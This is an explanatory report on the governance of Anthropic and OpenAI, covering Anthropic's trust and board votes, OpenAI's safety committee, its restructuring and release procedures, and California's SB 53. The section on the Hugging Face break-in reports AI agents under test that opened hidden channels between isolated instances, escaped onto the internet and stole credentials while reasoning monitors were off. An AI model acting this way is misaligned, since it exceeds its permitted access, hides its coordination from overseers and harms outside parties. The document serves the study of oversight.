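A third private document, the Investors' Rights Agreement, was more clearly connected to the board's powers. Earlier versions of the charter let this agreement list decisions that needed the approval of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61% of the directors. The Trust's three directors would have made up only 60% of a five-member board, so they would have needed the support of either that director or the one elected by holders of voting common stock. Outsiders could not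 tell whether the list covered minor financial matters or decisions as important as dismissing the chief executive. By September 2026 the charter no longer contained this clause.

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal still described the Trust as opaque. It reported that undisclosed rules governed a body that could fill four of seven board seats and block important decisions (published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, 2026). Anthropic filed to go public four days later. The filing's 33 exhibits included the trust agreement, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). For the Trust's first three years, though, the public had to judge it largely from the charter and from descriptions by the company and its lawyers.

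### Who served as trustees

The first five trustees came mostly from research institutes and charities. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, which does research for the American government, and Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, led the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which provides health programmes in poor countries, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports effective altruism projects.

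Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The Trust did not announce a new member until June 2025. It therefore gained the right to elect most of Anthropic's board while two of its own five seats were empty.

| Trustee | Main field | Period on the Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health | From 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Security and policy research | 2023 |
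| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global health and development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Charity management | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | From June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and government | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics | From July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Physics | From October 2026 |

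The newer trustees are better known in government and universities than in AI safety research. When Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, joined the Trust, Anthropic pointed to the growing effect of advanced AI on national security. In January 2026 the Trust added Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic (2026) also announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Cuéllar had some direct experience of AI policy because he had helped lead California's working group on the most advanced models.

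Bernanke, who joined in July, chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks. Anthropic (2026) said he could help it anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He was Harvard's dean of science and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that his appointment left one seat vacant. Based on the announced appointments and departures, the Trust had fewer than five members from December 2023 until at least late October 2026.

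The vacant seat had been Cuéllar's. After about seven months of overseeing Anthropic on the public's behalf, he left in August 2026 to become its first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But a person who hopes to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with its management, even without owning shares. Regulators often deal with this problem by making officials wait before they join a company they have overseen. Whatever rules the Trust had in August allowed him to go straight to Anthropic.

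### Which directors the Trust elected

The Trust planned to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023. In May 2024, Anthropic announced the choice of Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent. Neither the Trust nor the company explained the delay, and AI Lab Watch was still asking about the delay after reading the charter.

Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's first White House, followed in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not mention that the Trust had elected Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination, since other shareholders had filled the remaining seats.

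On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board, which had grown to seven seats. The majority came well within the four years the company had promised in 2023, but about 17 months after the Trust had gained the right to it. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asks whether the Trust really elects most of the board, as promised, and answers "Kinda".

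The Trust's majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, which left the Trust with three directors on the board, the same number as the founders and investors. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October.

These directors have more experience of running large organisations than of AI safety, but they hold positions that matter for safety decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings as lead independent director. A drug company's chief executive is used to deciding whether there is good enough evidence about a product's dangers to sell it, which is at least a related skill.

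### The charge that the Trust is powerless

AI Lab Watch made the best-known case against the Trust in 2024, before it had seen the charter. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could act against shareholders' wishes. Shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how many shareholders had to agree. Amazon and Google had invested heavily and might together hold a large share of the votes. Even if shareholders never used this power, the threat of it might keep the trustees from opposing them.

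Morley and colleagues had written that the company and large groups of shareholders could enforce the Trust, and AI Lab Watch worried that this would let them control it. The author also reasoned that publishing the percentages would have had little downside for Anthropic, so the company had probably kept them private because they would look bad.

Under the charter, investors needed the support of most of the directors, plus either the founders' separate approval or nearly all the votes, to reach the required supermajority. Amazon and Google turned out to hold no voting shares. Anthropic later described the owners of its non-voting Class N stock as mainly "strategic business partners". The percentages were also stricter than the author had feared, which weakens the argument from silence. Companies keep many contracts private out of habit, even when they contain nothing embarrassing.

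Every purpose trust needs an enforcer, who can ask a judge to make the trustees follow the trust's terms but has no right to give them orders, so the worry about enforcement was partly a misunderstanding. The arrangement still has a weakness, because the company and its investors are unlikely to sue trustees for being too friendly to the company.

AI Lab Watch read the charter and found no serious problems, which it called a "small positive update", but said its concerns remained. Its main concern was that the trust agreement could give shareholders powers not listed in the charter.

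A high threshold also protects the trustees mainly against a single investor or a faction. They need protection most when everyone with money in the company opposes them, which is when a supermajority is easiest to assemble. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, more than nine in ten employees and the largest investor sided against the directors within days. If Anthropic's founders and investors had been equally united against the Trust, even the thresholds in force from November 2025 might not have protected it.

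Fortune (2026) called the supermajority power a "kill switch". According to a paper it reported on, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but leaves the tension between mission and investors unresolved. The power does have a legitimate use, because the trustees choose their own successors, so a Trust that became corrupt or stopped functioning could not be removed by an ordinary vote. AI Lab Watch accepted that someone else might need power over the Trust in such a case and objected mainly to the secrecy.

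One reader of the critique objected more generally that few boards and similar bodies work well, and that outsiders should assume the worst until they see good evidence. Another asked whether such bodies fail because their rules are weak or because the people in them do not use their powers. The charter is evidence about the rules. The Trust's record, which includes long vacancies on both the Trust and the board, matters more for judging whether people use their powers.

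Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Since Christiano left in April 2024, the Trust has announced no new member whose main work was technical AI safety, although Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the expertise it wants in trustees.

Trustees do not need to know how to train a model to choose a capable director or notice that a chief executive is avoiding their questions. Without that knowledge, they would find it harder to judge management's claim that a safeguard works. Morley and colleagues describe a right to resources as well as information, so the trustees could ask the company to fund independent advice. Without such advice, they would have to rely on the staff whose work they were checking.

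The Trust has begun to say a little more in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary by the trustees. The law does not require the company to publish the report or include an outside commentary. The trustees can use the commentary to regularly record any disagreements.

### A tied vote in the autumn of 2026

The empty board seat had a practical consequence. loops lists who elected each director as of 7 October 2026:

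| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Voting preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

A hypothetical case illustrates how the rules would handle a split board. The three directors elected by the Trust want to postpone a new model, and the other three want to release it. Nothing suggests that the real directors vote in blocs, and all of them owe the company the same duties.

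Under the usual rule, a motion fails if the votes are equal, so the result would depend on the motion's wording. A tied vote on approving the release would leave the model unreleased, while a tied vote on postponing it would let management go ahead if it already had permission.

Anthropic's charter, however, gives the chief executive a second vote in a tie, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei could therefore approve the release by 4 votes to 3 or defeat a postponement by the same margin. The Trust had the right to choose most of the directors, but the chief executive those directors were supposed to oversee would decide a tied vote.

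In a vote on whether to dismiss Amodei, he would have a conflict of interest and could not use the second vote. If he cast his ordinary vote, the result would be 3 to 3 and he would keep his job. If he stayed away from the meeting, three of the five directors present could dismiss him, unless some other agreement required more votes. The Trust's directors might therefore be able to remove the chief executive even when they could not delay his product.

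With a fourth director, the trustees' appointees could win either vote by 4 to 3 if they all agreed. As far as the charter shows, the trustees did not need the company's permission to fill the seat, and could have done so with a signed document once they had a candidate. loops thought they should "really get on" with it. They had some reason to be careful, because their choice would join the board shortly before one of the largest stock market listings ever. But the search had already taken about five months, and until it ended, Amodei would have the deciding vote whenever the other directors split evenly along these lines.

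## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the conditions set by two states, 2024 to 2026

After its 2023 crisis, OpenAI kept its nonprofit's power to choose the company's directors and added a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC belongs to the board of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The committee had much less power at first, but it can now directly stop the release of a model that the chief executive has approved.

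### From an advisory committee to an independent one

OpenAI's board set up the SSC on 28 May 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together ran the company's research on controlling future AI systems, had left earlier that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

OpenAI (2024) put four directors on the committee: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman, the chief executive. They had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. The committee could only advise, and Altman would be helping to review his own decisions. Fortune wrote that his place on it might attract scrutiny, because Leike had left over a long disagreement with the company's leaders.

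Two new directors joined the committee that summer: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies how to make AI models withstand attacks. In September 2024, when the 90 days were up, the SSC became an independent oversight committee chaired by Kolter, as announced in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and Taylor left it. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. It had already reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI had released four days before the announcement.

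The nonprofit's directors had approved the committee's powers by unanimous written consent the day before the announcement. The consent document is still private, although the later agreements with the two states rely on it.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

While OpenAI was strengthening the committee, it was planning to take the business away from the nonprofit that the committee belonged to. In December 2024 it announced that a new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, and would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

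OpenAI could not easily do this without the consent of Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where the nonprofit has its headquarters. Both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

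In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the plan and said the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. It has an interest in saying so, but the campaigners who opposed the plan also give the states most of the credit.

Those campaigners continued to object in May. Their coalition, Not For Private Gain, which includes lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the advocacy group Encode AI, sent a letter a week later with its remaining objections. It feared that directors who had to balance the mission against investors' returns would put returns first. Bonta and Jennings negotiated with OpenAI until late October 2025, when both agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for 20 commitments from the company.

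Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the old one and the abandoned plan. The table gives the main points.

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission rank above profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
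| Can the attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the 20 commitments |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The coalition called the outcome much better than the plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It also objected to the Foundation's right to receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity" if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That right gives the Foundation, which is supposed to slow the company down when necessary, a financial reason to want fast growth. The incentive is weaker than a personal shareholding because the money would go to charity and not to the directors,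 but directors who care about curing diseases may still feel it.

### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation controls the company through Class N shares, which are unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting stock of the same name. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its assets, create other shares that elect directors, or weaken the Class N shares.

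The Foundation can also remove directors, but so can the other shareholders. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12-month period. The company's board had nine members in September 2026, so the limit would be three.

Such a vote would be hard to win. If every share counts equally and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. New investors may since have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the requirement to roughly 86%. The Foundation would also choose the replacements, so shareholders could remove a director who held back a profitable model but could not install someone who would release it.

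### What directors may consider

The states also changed how OpenAI's directors must decide safety and security issues. Directors of a PBC may usually balance different interests, but on these issues OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

Directors therefore do not have to justify the lost revenue when they vote to delay a model, and they cannot give revenue as a reason to release one. But the clause does not require caution. A director who sincerely believes that a new model will speed up medical research, or that OpenAI must stay ahead of less careful rivals, can vote for a quick release based on the mission alone. It would also be hard to prove that a director who gave these reasons was really thinking about the share price.

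The clause's scope is uncertain. It covers every decision the SSC's members make in that role, but OpenAI has not explained what else it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain describes it as regrettable that the clause did not clearly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission.

### The power to halt a release

The SSC can require the company to take safety measures, "up to and including halting the release" of a model. This power applies even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so the committee can act if it decides that the thresholds are too weak or that the tests missed something.

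The agreement with the California Attorney General also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The wording of the contract determines whether an ordinary release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee steps in. California was to receive a copy, but the public has not seen it.

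OpenAI must tell California in advance about any important change to the SSC's authority. This makes it harder for the Foundation's board to weaken the committee quietly, although the requirement does not give the state a veto.

### Separate directors, staff and notice to the states

The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Kolter, the chair, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He must receive the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety. The directors of 2023 depended heavily on Altman for such information. Kolter has a firmer right to it, but the rule does not entitle him to information that management withholds from the company's board.

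Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the SSC could therefore have as many researchers as the Foundation's directors think it should.

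The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. This gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. The notice requirement does not cover model releases. The state hears about the company's work mainly at regular meetings, twice a year with members of a Foundation committee and every three months with senior executives.

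Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would first have to find out that this had happened.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

The company makes its own decision before the SSC gets involved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), published six months before the restructuring, sets out the procedure. It covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

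The framework has two capability levels. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, for example by helping someone with only basic training to create a known biological weapon. A Critical model could create a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a new pathogen as deadly as the worst known ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

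If a new model may have reached the High level for biological weapons, staff first run automated tests and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials by outside experts.

If the model has reached the level, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each one, how well each safeguard worked in tests, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient.

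The group may also consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's.

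The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can accept the remaining risk against the group's advice. The framework also lets the chief executive decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". As the table shows, little of this process is independent of management before the SSC becomes involved.

| Decision-maker | Who chooses the members | Role in a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Recommends |
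| Chief executive or delegate | The company's board chooses the chief executive | Decides |
| SSC | The Foundation's board | Can review the decision, demand information, require safeguards or halt the release |
| Foundation's board | Its own directors | Can reverse the decision |

Under the framework, the SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports when it needs them. The framework never requires the committee to act, even when a model reaches a particular capability level, members of the advisory group disagree, or a decision goes against the group's advice. It also sets no waiting period in which the committee could act.

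In practice, the SSC seems to review important models routinely. OpenAI (2025) told an international AI summit that the committee oversees major model releases, and Kolter has testified about a "final review". Сизов (2026), retelling a report by the news site TechCrunch in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, goes further, writing that the SSC makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model. The published framework does not require this, though the unpublished contract may.

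For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasons for going ahead and, for models above the High threshold, its safeguards. It may redact or summarise these to protect trade secrets or safety. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, but the framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public what the group advised or what the SSC did, so outsiders may not learn whether any committee member objected to a release.

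In 2026, a dispute arose over who prepares these reports. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether the team still exists affects the SSC because the committee reviews evidence that OpenAI's staff produce.

### What California's SB 53 adds

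OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework voluntarily. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests its models against them;
- chooses safeguards and checks that they are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
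- uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and responds to serious incidents;
- makes sure, through its internal governance, that staff carry all this out.

The law's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must review their frameworks every year, publicly explain important changes, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

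SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance but lets the developer decide how to design it. The law does not require an independent committee or any director without a financial stake. A developer whose chief executive decides everything could probably comply by describing that arrangement accurately. The SSC's powers go well beyond the law's requirements and come from OpenAI's agreements with the states.

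Developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including failures to follow their own frameworks. That gives companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and the newer document omits this requirement. It also changes work with outside testers to something OpenAI "may" do. It deals mostly with models that OpenAI releases, while the framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally.

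OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. This may well be true of its staff's daily work. But if only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without incurring the law's penalty.

### Known delays and an outside assessment

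The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He also said that its requests for more information before a final review had held up releases "in many other times", and that nobody had pushed back.

This sworn evidence shows that the committee does more than receive reports. It also shows how the weaker powers work in practice, because a question that takes staff two weeks to answer can delay a model as effectively as an order. Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long, or whether the company changed them as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to the company.

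In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed how well OpenAI had kept the 20 commitments.

| Verdict | Number of commitments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power over directors; the SSC's power to require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The SSC's contractual approval right; meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Protection of teenagers |
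| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| Too early or unclear | 3 | A second separate director; the annual report; the company board's own committees |

The largest group is commitments that the coalition presumed OpenAI was keeping because it had found no sign otherwise. Outsiders have very little evidence for checking most of these. The coalition had opposed the restructuring, so its favourable verdicts deserve some weight.

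Its doubt about the duty to consider only the mission is less well supported. It relies on safety failures at OpenAI, including the break-in in July 2026. Those failures show that the company's precautions were inadequate, but not that directors were thinking about profit, since people who care only about the mission can also be careless or badly informed.

The complaint about resources is stronger. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to manage grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

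Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so his remark may be weak evidence about the SSC. But the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what support it needs, so if the committee has no staff, it is probably because the directors haven't asked for any.

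### The same people on both boards

In September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors for ignoring safety, most of its own directors would be voting on their own removal. Not For Private Gain warns that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control becomes "effectively meaningless".

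Many of them also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. The coalition counts six:

- Altman has invested in companies that supply OpenAI or work with it.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and the bank BNY, which are also customers.

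The agreements with the states allow this. The company's board decides for itself whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgment.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement protected the mission better than the earlier proposals. She also complained that companies like OpenAI have to publish so little that nobody can really tell how well they are governed.

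OpenAI replies that it has separated the people who matter most for safety. Kolter has never sat on the new company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. It said that its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and that the two states' reviews had improved the framework.

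Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify themselves, which is hard to do with the SSC.

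He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The Foundation says he will take no part in matters there that involve OpenAI, or in any model evaluations.

His appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director, clearly meets Delaware's condition. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. If "current" meant someone already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025, one of the existing directors would also have had to leave the company's board. The word can just as easily mean anyone serving when the year ended, and Not For Private Gain doesn't raise the point.

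The reply answers part of the criticism. Kolter and Christiano, the two separate directors, both sit on the committee that can halt a release, so the separation is greatest in the body that would decide a dispute over a model. But if all the members from September 2024 remain, they hold two of the five seats and would need another vote to order a halt. Shared directors also have a large majority on the Foundation's board, which chooses the committee's members.

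Directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans and finances at first hand, and they can use their seats on the company's board to carry out decisions they make at the Foundation. A completely separate board would be more independent but might know much less; some OpenAI directors first heard about ChatGPT after its launch. Giving separate directors a right to attend the company's meetings is an attempt to get both independence and knowledge.

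### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. The break-in was the hardest test so far of the new oversight arrangements. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability.

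Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. By 12 May, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which incidentally erased the board, and restarted the tests three days later.

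The agents then found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They stole internal credentials from Hugging Face and copied some of its private code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had not been running its monitors for the models' written reasoning on these tests.

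OpenAI is known to have said only one thing about the SSC's role, that the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not known whether the committee had heard about the message board, the decision of 27 June or the restart on 7 July. Kolter had not commented publicly by 11 September, according to Сизов.

The SSC's power to halt a release was no help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. But the committee's authority also covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", so it could have ordered a stop to the tests in June or July if it had known enough to do so.

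Part-time directors cannot take part in every decision about whether to stop an experiment, but they can insist on rules in advance. The SSC could have required monitoring of every test in which safeguards were reduced, or an automatic stop and a report to the committee whenever agents escaped their restrictions. Either staff did not follow such rules, or the rules did not exist and the committee had missed a serious gap.

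Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so the break-in does not show that OpenAI's structure is worse than others. The Anthropic and Meta incidents, however, began with an outside contractor's mistakes. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because staff had seen early signs and failed to deal with them properly.

### Astra and the pause in training

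OpenAI faced a second safety decision within weeks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. If a model was Critical, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified strong enough safeguards. The framework did not yet contain any, because OpenAI had planned to add them later, before a model reached that level.

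eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it tightened security and prepared a new version of the framework. Some work on Astra that already met the stricter security requirements continued. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and the company released it within days.

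Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI credit for the pause but objects that the company was inventing safeguards "at the moment of need". A framework is meant to settle the standard before anyone knows how much a delay will cost. OpenAI instead set the standard for Astra while preparing to sell the model. Four weeks after the release, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on rules for the safety documents it thought every large training run of this type should have.

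The pause shows that OpenAI would give up some speed for safety, at least for a few weeks and under intense public attention. It shows less about the SSC, because the coalition describes the pause as the company's own action. If the committee had the final decision on releases, it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it, and its reasons would be the best available evidence of how it weighs a known danger against the mission. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain the SSC's decisions in the company's first annual mission report, due that autumn.

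### Dismissed employees and California's lawsuit

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work openly with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that investigated the break-in. All three denied leaking information about a new model design to the press, and said they had followed the company's rules at the time.

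The letter gives only their side, but their warning directly concerns the committee, which has no known staff and relies on employees to report problems. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but this is of little use if people think they will lose their jobs for speaking up. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could also give the SSC information that does not depend on management.

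On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Not For Private Gain had made much the same argument two months earlier, citing the warnings staff had seen in May and June. In its account, OpenAI stresses that the agents got past existing controls and that nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face.

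A year earlier, California had agreed not to oppose the restructuring, partly because OpenAI promised that the SSC would oversee safety. The lawsuit comes too late to prevent the harm, which was the committee's job, but it could bring out evidence that OpenAI has not volunteered. If the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, the state can ask when the SSC first learned about the message board and what the committee did next.

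## How Anthropic's risk findings pass through management, the board and the Trust, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's charter does not give the Trust the power to halt a model's release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, so the trustees mostly have to act through the directors they elect. Their direct role in risk decisions comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new version requires the Trust's approval when the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks its rivals already create. Otherwise, management decides and then informs the trustees.

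### The policy before 2026

Anthropic's board approved the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and any later change needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company carries out the policy.

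The board was also supposed to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. At the same time, it admitted some small breaches of the policy in its first year, which are listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that the breaches posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

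Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required staff to first write a Capability Report on each important model. The report had to show that the model was safely below certain danger thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If staff could not show this, the model needed stronger protections, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and a Safeguards Report showing that they worked.

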